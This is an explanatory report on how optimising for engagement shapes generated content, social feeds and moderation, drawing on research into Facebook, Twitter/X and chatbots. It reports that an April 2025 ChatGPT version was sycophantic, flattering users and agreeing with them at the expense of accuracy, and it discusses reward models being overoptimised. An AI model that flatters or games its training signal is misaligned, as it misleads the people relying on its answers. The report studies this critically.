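# Optimising generative AI for engagement: effects on content quality and moderation

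## What is optimised, and what counts as quality

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. They run on language models, programs that have learned to write by processing very large amounts of text. The companies behind these products can record whether people click on each output, reply to it, rate it, or come back the next day. Optimising for engagement means using those records to decide what the product will give people in future, with the aim of raising measured use.

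Optimising for engagement is older than chatbots. Social media companies built their feeds on it, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that most large platforms order posts mainly by how likely each user is to engage with them. The same kind of selection can now act on a machine that writes the content itself, and a very large number of people use such machines. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from the end of September, puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, though the company did not say how many of them use ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News.

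*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. The app had already passed a billion by 11 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Google's monthly total can't be compared directly with OpenAI's weekly one, because someone who opens an app once a month would count in Google's total but, in most weeks, not in OpenAI's. Neither total shows how heavily people use the products, and Rijo notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave no figure for daily use.

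### Chatbot replies and posts in a feed

Engagement can shape generated content in two settings, and it is worth keeping them apart because the selection works on different things.

In one kind of optimisation, a company trains or chooses a model using its own users' reactions. The company collects ratings and usage records, adjusts the model to give more of the replies people seemed to like, and then releases the adjusted model to all users. Usually only the person who asked sees a given reply.

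The other is a ranked feed, a stream of posts that an algorithm orders by its prediction of how the user will respond. People can make posts for such a feed with generative tools that may not have been trained on engagement. For example, someone can generate and post two hundred pictures of a kitten in a flood, learn which one the ranking algorithm shows to the most people, and make more like it.

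This affects who can fix a problem. A chatbot company makes the model and sets its rules, so it can change millions of future replies by changing one model. A social platform often had no part in making the kitten image, and the company that made the image generator often has no control over the feed. Some firms own both a feed and a generator, but they still have to solve the two problems separately.

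### What the companies measure

Engagement is any measured use of a product, such as clicks, replies, time spent, messages sent or return visits. If a man sends a chatbot eleven messages about fixing a leaking dishwasher, all eleven count as engagement, whether he enjoyed the conversation or kept writing because the first ten answers were wrong.

User approval is narrower, covering only explicit positive reactions to an output, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or a vote for one answer over another. For example, a student pastes in a cover letter, the chatbot calls it compelling, and she taps the thumbs-up. The company now knows that she liked the reply, but neither of them knows yet whether the letter will get her an interview.

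Stated preference is what people say they want when asked, and it can differ from what their behaviour suggests. A woman who opens celebrity gossip every evening may say in a survey that she would like to see less of it. Platforms collect such answers with short questions about a single post, for example whether it was worth the reader's time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that these surveys have the advantage of letting the platform choose at random whom to ask. A small fraction of users often accounts for most of the clicks and likes, so engagement data mostly describe that fraction. A weakness of surveys is that people may give the answer that sounds respectable.

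Return visits are harder to classify. Cunningham and colleagues give them a separate name, retention, because they reflect a choice to use the platform at all rather than a reaction to one item. They are still measured use, however, which matters when reading companies' accounts of their own goals. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also wrote that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, since people come back to things that are useful.

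Return visits are a reasonable but limited measure of usefulness, because people also come back out of habit or loneliness, and a count cannot separate these reasons from usefulness. A company can therefore stop optimising for time spent and still be optimising for engagement. OpenAI also argues that its interests match its users', because people who get real help will keep paying for a subscription. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models and well-being, argues instead that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less. Both arguments could be true of different users of the same product.

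### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Clicks, thumbs-ups and survey answers are proxies, measurable quantities that someone optimises in place of the thing they want. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives several examples. A company counts clicks to learn what people like, and a school system uses test scores to judge which teachers are effective. Google took hours spent watching YouTube as a sign of how happy viewers were with the videos.

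A proxy can mislead even when nobody is trying to push it up. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study of which facts in a patient's medical record best predict a later stroke. Among the strongest predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, which make no sense as risk factors. The records showed who had received a stroke diagnosis rather than who had had a stroke. People who often see doctors receive more diagnoses of most kinds, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

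A proxy tends to become less reliable once it becomes a goal. In the early 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had moved steadily with it, and in most cases the relationship broke down after they adopted the target. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern, now known as Goodhart's law, in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

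In the 2000s, for example, the government set targets for waiting times in English emergency departments. Some hospitals responded by making patients wait in queues of ambulances, or by putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but Thomas and Uminsky report that the figure was 69% in a survey of patients.

Another of their examples is closer to generated text. At least 22 US states used software that graded student essays mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. The software gave good scores to gibberish that a computer program had generated at random using plenty of sophisticated words.

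Machine learning is especially prone to this problem because training adjusts a model to improve a score, so the measure is the target from the start. A hospital manager has to think of the trick with the stretchers, but a model can drift towards whatever raises the score without anyone at the company intending or noticing it.

Not every proxy fails. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, where it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. A high score is still informative if the errors are always modest, but if a few are very large, a hard search for the highest score is likely to find them. Researchers use the term overoptimisation when optimising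 a proxy keeps raising its score while the real goal stalls or gets worse. The proof applies to proxies in general, so only evidence about thumbs-ups or return visits can show how large the errors in those signals are.

### How a language model learns from human feedback

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet very good at answering questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company does next. It trains the base model on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then it runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring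 answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The scores come from several sources, with different weights. Some concern whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. Human judgement commonly comes from raters who compare candidate answers and pick the one they prefer. People cannot rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices and use its scores instead. These scores are a proxy for the raters' opinions, which are themselves a proxy for the quality of the answer.

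Before a wide release, the company may also run an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their behaviour. OpenAI tests new models on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. Such tests provide good evidence about what the company records, but little about anything else. In April 2025, a version of ChatGPT did well in these tests, but OpenAI began to withdraw it within days of its release because it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

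So a measure of engagement can enter at different points, and the claim that a company "optimises for clicks" is vaguer than it sounds. Cunningham and colleagues list four things it might mean on a social platform:

- the whole company, or a team in it, has the number as an overall goal
- a team has to raise it over six to twelve months, compared with a group of users who never received the team's changes
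- it helps decide, after a test of a week or two, whether a new feature launches
- a prediction of it is part of the formula that ranks each post

Much the same is true of chatbots, where the training reward takes the place of the ranking formula. A company could truthfully say that it does not train its model on return visits and still launch whichever version brings more people back.

### What "low quality" can mean

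People who complain that engagement lowers the quality of content may have quite different faults in mind.

Some content is false or careless, such as a summary that misstates the article or a chatbot's citation of a book that does not exist. Slop, which is generated content made cheaply and in volume with little care for accuracy or value to the reader, is mostly of this kind. Factual errors do not depend on who is reading, and a person with enough time and knowledge can usually find them.

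Other content is accurate and competent, but the user would not value it on reflection. For example, a man might enjoy an hour with a chatbot that agrees his sister is being unreasonable, then wish a week later that he had called her. Anderson and colleagues focus mainly on conversations like this, about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. They argue that training on human preferences works well when users can judge success at once, such as by running code, and badly when the result appears days or weeks later. Regret and progress towards a goal are hard to observe at scale and to trace to one reply, so training relies on immediate signals.

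One objection is that somebody has to decide what the user would value on reflection, and a company that overrules people's choices for their own good is being paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this danger and want an optional mode in which the model has to justify disagreeing with the user, who can overrule it.

Another kind of content harms the user or other people, such as threats, fraud, encouragement to self-harm, or help with building a weapon. It overlaps with the other kinds, since a false medical claim can injure someone, but harmful content need not be false or careless. For example, a post that gives a stranger's home address to an angry crowd may be accurate.

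Content moderation means setting rules for content and enforcing them by removal, demotion, labelling, refusal or sanctions. It has mostly dealt with harm. The best evidence for this is that social platforms have put much of their effort against careless content into ranking scores instead of rules. Cunningham and colleagues describe how YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and how Facebook used similar scores against clickbait. People who posted clickbait had generally broken no rule, but their posts reached fewer people. Five of the seven platforms in the workshop behind the paper also used surveys about whether a post was worth someone's time to help rank content. Moderation and quality ranking were never fully separate, since platforms have long had rules against spam and Facebook used misinformation labels from outside organisations.

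OpenAI made a similar distinction for its chatbot. It wrote that, as of spring 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those on suicide or health. Its tests for hallucination, in which a model confidently invents things, served more to track progress than to stop a release, and it had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy. After withdrawing the April update, it committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. This was one company's commitment about its own procedures, but it meant that faults previously treated mainly as matters of product quality could now block a release.

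## What ranking by engagement did on social platforms

### How a ranked feed orders posts

A platform with a ranked feed has far more posts than it can show on a screen, so it has to put them in order. Twitter (now X) published its formula for this on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A machine-learning model, trained on how people reacted to earlier posts, estimates the chance that a user will like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The platform multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results to score the post, and sorts the posts by score.

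Suppose a woman's feed has two posts, a friend's photo of a new puppy and a neighbour's complaint about parking permits. The model predicts that she is more likely to like the puppy photo and more likely to reply to the complaint. A like has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply has weight 2 | Score if a reply has weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
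| Parking complaint | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

For the same woman and the same posts, changing only the weight of a reply in the formula can change which post ranks first. The puppy post ranks first at a weight of 2 and the complaint at a weight of 10, with the order flipping at 5.

The weights on real platforms can be more uneven than this. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that a reply at first had 27 times the weight of a repost and a like had half the weight of a repost, so one reply counted as much as 54 likes. X's documentation for its 2026 feed still describes a weighted combination of predicted reactions. An unsigned blog post, JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, interprets the recent code as making about sixty predictions for each post, with weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for reporting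 the post.

Each weight multiplies a prediction about one viewer, not a count of what other people have done, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare reactions also need large weights to have much effect on the score. If replies are fifty times rarer than likes, a weight fifty times larger makes the two contribute equally to the score on average.

No one can tell from the formula which posts will do well, either. Narayanan points out that a post's success depends on the trained models, which Twitter did not release, and on how users and the algorithm respond to each other over time. Researchers need experiments or a company's internal records to learn what people saw. Facebook's records of a 2018 change later leaked.

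### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017 Facebook's users were liking, resharing and commenting on posts less than they used to. Rachel Metz of CNN Business reports that the company came up with a plan that December to rebuild its News Feed around a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the change in January 2018. He said that interacting with other people was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to go down. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found that the company also wanted to stop the fall in comments and other interactions.

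Facebook gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or message thirty. It then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The five-point reactions included the angry face, according to Nieman Lab (2021). *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, another account of the leaked documents, gives a range of 15 to 30 points for a comment in January 2018, and 0 to 2 points for an emoji reaction by September 2020. On this scale, a friendly comment earned no more points than an equally long insulting one.

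The change mostly met the company's own targets. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly, and tests in August 2018 showed that daily user numbers had mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many users told Facebook's data scientists in repeated surveys that summer that the quality of their feeds had got worse.

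Publishers and political parties adapted to the new ranking. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's successes that year was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that such attacks got the most engagement and "you use what works".

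Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen, so Peretti had a reason to complain, and the Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that rise followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier however posts were ranked.

Facebook's own tests are better evidence. Its algorithm gave a post extra credit if it predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. The tests showed that reducing this credit for posts about health and civic matters reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo she wrote that Zuckerberg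 was open to a test, but that Facebook would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, short for "meaningful social interactions", was a metric Facebook had introduced two years earlier as a proxy for well-being.

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That fairly answers the charge that Facebook is to blame for political division in general, but the company's researchers had claimed only that the new ranking rewarded outrage and falsehood. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to accepting that claim. He said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company now thought the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as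 politics. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

### Why more use can mean less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform could make the same mistake as Facebook even if it had no commercial motives and cared only about its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping someone would take them away.

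In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and looks at posts one at a time. If a post appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective side decides. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

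- p is the chance that a post appeals to the impulsive side, which the paper calls moreishness
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective side is still interested
- v is the average value of a post while that interest lasts
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time

The user looks at 1/(1 − q) posts on average before the reflective side has had enough, and gains v − W from each. Impulse then carries the user through another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of these wastes time worth W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts together gives:

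Posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table shows how this works for a user who gets 1.5 units of value from an interesting post and could get 1 unit by doing something else.

| Content | p | q | Posts viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
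| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 15 | 7.5 |

A platform can increase a user's session from 10 posts to 15 by making its content harder to stop viewing, which leaves the user with no value, or by keeping it interesting for longer, which increases the value the user gets by half. An A/B test that measures only session length would show the same improvement in both cases.

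If the platform makes its content any more moreish than this, a visit leaves the user worse off than not visiting. The user foresees that and stops coming, so sessions drop from 15 posts to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero value. This could explain why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

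Usually, though, content changes in several ways at once. A funnier video may be both better and harder to stop watching. In the model, engagement and value can then rise together for a while before value starts to fall. So the model does not imply that platforms should avoid everything that appeals to impulse.

The model makes some strong assumptions. It treats the reflective side as the real person and the impulsive side as an obstacle, which someone could reasonably deny. It also assumes that users accurately predict whether a visit will be worth it, which rules out habitual visits. Even within the model, coming back only shows that a visit is worth something, because a user who gains 0.1 from each visit returns just as reliably as one who gains 7.5.

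### What Twitter's algorithm showed people

The model shows that engagement and value can diverge, but not whether they do on any real platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the first ten from a chronological feed, which shows tweets from followed accounts, newest first, without using predictions. This comparison matters because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order.

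The users then rated all the tweets, mixed together at random. For each tweet, they judged what its author was feeling, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see similar tweets. The study reports its results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely the ratings of tweets in the chronological feed were spread.

Tweets that the algorithm picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, the largest effect across all tweets. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75 SD. The algorithm's picks were also more partisan and more hostile towards political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. After reading them, users felt worse about the other political side, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own. Readers felt more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness, and anger rose the most. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less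 angry, because they thought pleasant feelings would bring users back. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, instead of the users, judged the text of the tweets.

Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 SD, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. Greater use of a feed whose political tweets people liked less fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, though the audit did not measure impulse directly.

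Milli and colleagues took the twenty or so tweets that each user had rated and made a feed of the ten with the highest stated preference. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and it had less hostility between political groups. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Ranking by stated preference may therefore reinforce the views people already hold. However, twenty tweets is a very small pool, and the algorithm had chosen about half of them for engagement. Users might have welcomed a polite tweet from an opponent if the pool had included one.

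The audit was also a snapshot, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users overall. A ranking algorithm can have larger effects over time, because what people click on today changes what it promotes tomorrow. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested this feedback in a controlled experiment. Personalising the ranking and making it reward engagement led people to consume more ideologically extreme content and divided the audience further along political lines. This is still evidence about what people see and choose to read, and they might read an extreme article without coming to agree with it.

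### Whether feeds change what people believe

The first large experiments on this question suggested that changing the feed makes little difference to people's politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, moved a sample of consenting users to chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, perhaps because turning off the ranking also turns off the demotions built into it. Yet the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Reducing reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes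 us overblown?*

These experiments only switched the algorithm off, so they cannot rule out that it had an effect earlier. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching it both on and off, with 4,965 users of X over seven weeks in 2023. When people switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, their political views did not change, just as on Facebook. When people switched the other way, their engagement rose by 0.14 SD and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 SD. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

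The difference probably arose because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Users who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and would still see posts from those accounts if they later went back to a chronological feed. If the same thing had happened on Facebook before 2020, turning the ranking off afterwards would not have undone it. Another possibility is that the two groups differed to begin with. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which is not the default on X, and people who choose that setting may react differently to a new feed.

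Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects of engagement ranking depend on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences, so the conservative shift can't be assumed to happen everywhere. Although opinions changed, they found no effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's supporters).

Affective polarisation did change when researchers targeted hostile posts directly. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people before the 2024 US election. A language model identified posts that expressed hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for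 some people and added more of them for others.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0-to-100 scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The team equates each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true gain in warmth could plausibly range from almost nothing to about 4 degrees. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards, so they were probably short-lived.

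Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This makes it less clear that hostility spreads because it is engaging. It also seems to conflict with the finding by Milli and colleagues that Twitter's algorithm chose much angrier political tweets. The difference may be partly because Piccardi and colleagues could only compare posts that X's algorithm had already selected, so a moderate post had to be unusually engaging to be included.

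In a longer experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. They compared the platforms' normal ranking with five alternatives, which included promoting compassionate or well-reasoned posts while demoting insults, and adding news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. This result would be weak evidence by itself, because the researchers tested ten main outcomes and it was only just statistically significant. It is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size on a similar scale.

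The new rankings apparently made people a little less hostile to their political opponents, but had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

The platforms lost less engagement than one might expect. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, moving hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that even a chronological feed, which usually lowers engagement, would have raised it in about a third of the months studied. So a company's ranking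 does not necessarily maximise engagement, and some changes that help users may reduce it only slightly.

None of these experiments could test whether ranking changes what people write, as parties in Poland and Spain told Facebook's researchers it does. A party has no reason to tone down its posts when only a few thousand volunteers have a different feed. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, Stray and colleagues expect that politicians and journalists would adapt and that polarisation would fall further. The same process may have affected the audit of Twitter. If people had already learned to write angrier tweets because the algorithm promoted them, those tweets would have appeared in the chronological feed too, so Milli and colleagues would have underestimated the algorithm's effect.

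## How platforms moderated content and where it failed

Content moderation determines whether a post is allowed on a platform, while a ranking formula affects how many people see it. Most of the public evidence on moderation concerns Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021. The company has published its rules, some of its error rates and its replies to an outside appeals body.

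### From a written rule to an appeal

Suppose a man advertises a used paintball gun on Facebook, which does not let users sell firearms. Whether the post stays up depends first on how Facebook has written the rule. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what users post, so most of the rules are the company's own. In *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018), Facebook released the detailed version that its reviewers use. The rule against glorifying violence, for example, came with a list of 18 types of content to remove, including images of visible internal organs.

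Mark Zuckerberg described the whole system that November in a long note, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*. The full text is in an email from the files of the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020).

The platform then has to find the post. Another user may report it, or a classifier (a program that estimates the chance that a post breaks a rule) may flag it soon after it appears. Facebook relied on reports for most of its history, so somebody had to see a harmful post before the company could act. By autumn 2018, its software was the first to flag 96% of the nudity that Facebook removed, but only 52% of the hate speech. These figures cover only what Facebook removed, so they don't show how much it missed.

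They also count a late removal the same as an early one. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) uses a more informative measure called prevented engagement, which is the total engagement a post would probably have received minus what it received before deletion. By this measure, deleting a post that has already received nearly all its engagement has almost no effect.

If the classifier flags the paintball gun, a human reviewer may look at the photo and decide whether it shows a real firearm. In 2018 Facebook's reviewers checked more than two million items a day. Depending on the type of content, they made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten.

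Facebook has called its approach to moderation "remove, reduce, and inform" since 2016, according to its *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019). The company removes posts that break a rule, shows other problematic posts to fewer people, and adds information to some. Users who break rules can also collect strikes, which lead to restrictions on their accounts.

The choice of sanction affects later rule-breaking. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments. It compared otherwise similar comments that scored just above and just below the threshold at which Facebook's system acts. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of 20 or fewer comments, even among other participants. Hiding a comment had no significant effect. One likely reason is that Facebook tells authors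 when it deletes their comments but not when it hides them.

Finally, the man can appeal. Most appeals go back to Facebook, but a few reach the Oversight Board, an outside body that the company announced in 2018 and still funds through a trust. The Board makes binding decisions on individual posts and wider, non-binding recommendations. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. But the Board can hear only a tiny share of disputes. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals over posts it had removed as hateful.

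### Who does the reviewing

Volunteers did much of the moderation on early internet forums and chat services, as they still do on Reddit. Facebook's rules were informal at first. On a November 2018 press call (Facebook, 2018), Monika Bickert, who led the team that writes the rules, recalled that five years earlier the public version contained little more than a ban on bullying and hate speech.

By the time of that call, about 30,000 people worked on enforcing the rules. Facebook (2018) wrote a month later that its reviewers worked in more than 50 languages at over 20 sites, in countries including Morocco, the Philippines and Latvia. Many worked for contractors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

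Moderators may spend their working days looking at beheadings, child abuse and suicides. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. In a later case in Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. Those moderators were suing, so the figure does not measure how common the disorder is among moderators generally.

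*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) notes that critics have called Sama, the contractor in the Kenyan case, a "sweatshop" because of its low pay and treatment of staff. Outsourcing can also blur who is responsible for working conditions. In the related business of labelling data to train AI, companies have used contractors in poorer countries to deny that responsibility, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

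### Why most flags can be wrong

If few posts break the rules, most of the posts that even an accurate classifier flags will be acceptable. Suppose 1 million out of 1 billion posts break a rule, and a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 900,000 and misses 100,000, but it also flags almost 10 million acceptable posts, so only about 8% of its flags are right.

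The platform can improve on this by raising the threshold, the score at which it acts on a post. The table compares this classifier at its original threshold and at two invented higher ones. The "medium" threshold catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable posts, and the "high" one catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.01%. The last two columns assume that people check every flagged post and misjudge one in ten violations and one in ten acceptable posts, which is close to the error rate Zuckerberg gave.

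| Threshold | Violations flagged | Acceptable posts flagged | Flags that are right | Removals that are right after review | Violations left up after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900,000 | 9,990,000 | 8% | 45% | 190,000 |
| Medium | 700,000 | 999,000 | 41% | 86% | 370,000 |
| High | 500,000 | 99,900 | 83% | 98% | 550,000 |

At the low threshold, human review isn't enough. Reviewers would correctly remove 810,000 posts but wrongly remove 999,000, and at two million posts a day they would need more than five days to finish. Review works much better at the higher thresholds, but reviewers never see the violations that the classifier misses.

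A platform therefore has to choose which mistake to prefer, and it can choose differently for each rule. A low threshold makes sense for posts suggesting that someone may be about to attempt suicide, because an unnecessary check does little harm, but it makes less sense for insults. Targets can distort the choice. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, points out that deadlines for handling reports can push platforms to remove too much, and that rising totals look like progress whether or not moderation improves.

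### Posts that come close to the line

Removing posts more accurately would still leave the problem of borderline content, which comes close to breaking a rule without breaking it. In his 2018 note, Zuckerberg wrote that "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed", people engage more with content as it gets closer to the line, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

He said this held for almost every category of content. Photos with revealing clothes or suggestive poses had received more engagement on average, as had offensive posts that fell just short of Facebook's definition of hate speech. If Facebook banned the suggestive poses, he expected people to engage most with whatever was closest to the new line. His remedy was to show posts to fewer people as they approached the line, so that people would no longer gain from being provocative. He wanted to apply this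 to recommendations of groups and pages as well as to the feed.

The note gives no figures for the curve and does not explain how Facebook measured a post's distance from the line. It also leaves unclear why the curve exists. Engagement might rise with how shocking a post is, regardless of where the line is, so the most engaging allowed posts would always be those next to it. Or people might find posts more interesting because they are nearly forbidden, in which case moving the line would change which posts interested them. Demotion could work in either case, but if shock alone explains the curve, a stricter rule would at least remove the most shocking posts.

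Outside researchers have come closest to testing the claim by hiding offensive posts and watching what users did. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues did this with a browser extension on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The study had 742 users, and those with toxic posts hidden spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, according to *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a ProMarket article by one of the researchers. They spent more time on other platforms, such as Reddit.

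In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. Some of those posts also made people want more money to read similar ones. This supports the claim that people may engage with content they would rather not see.

Two larger trials found no effect on engagement. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, studied 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the second trial, software scored posts and comments as people wrote them and hid the offensive ones from the feed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but people visited, read and posted as much as before.

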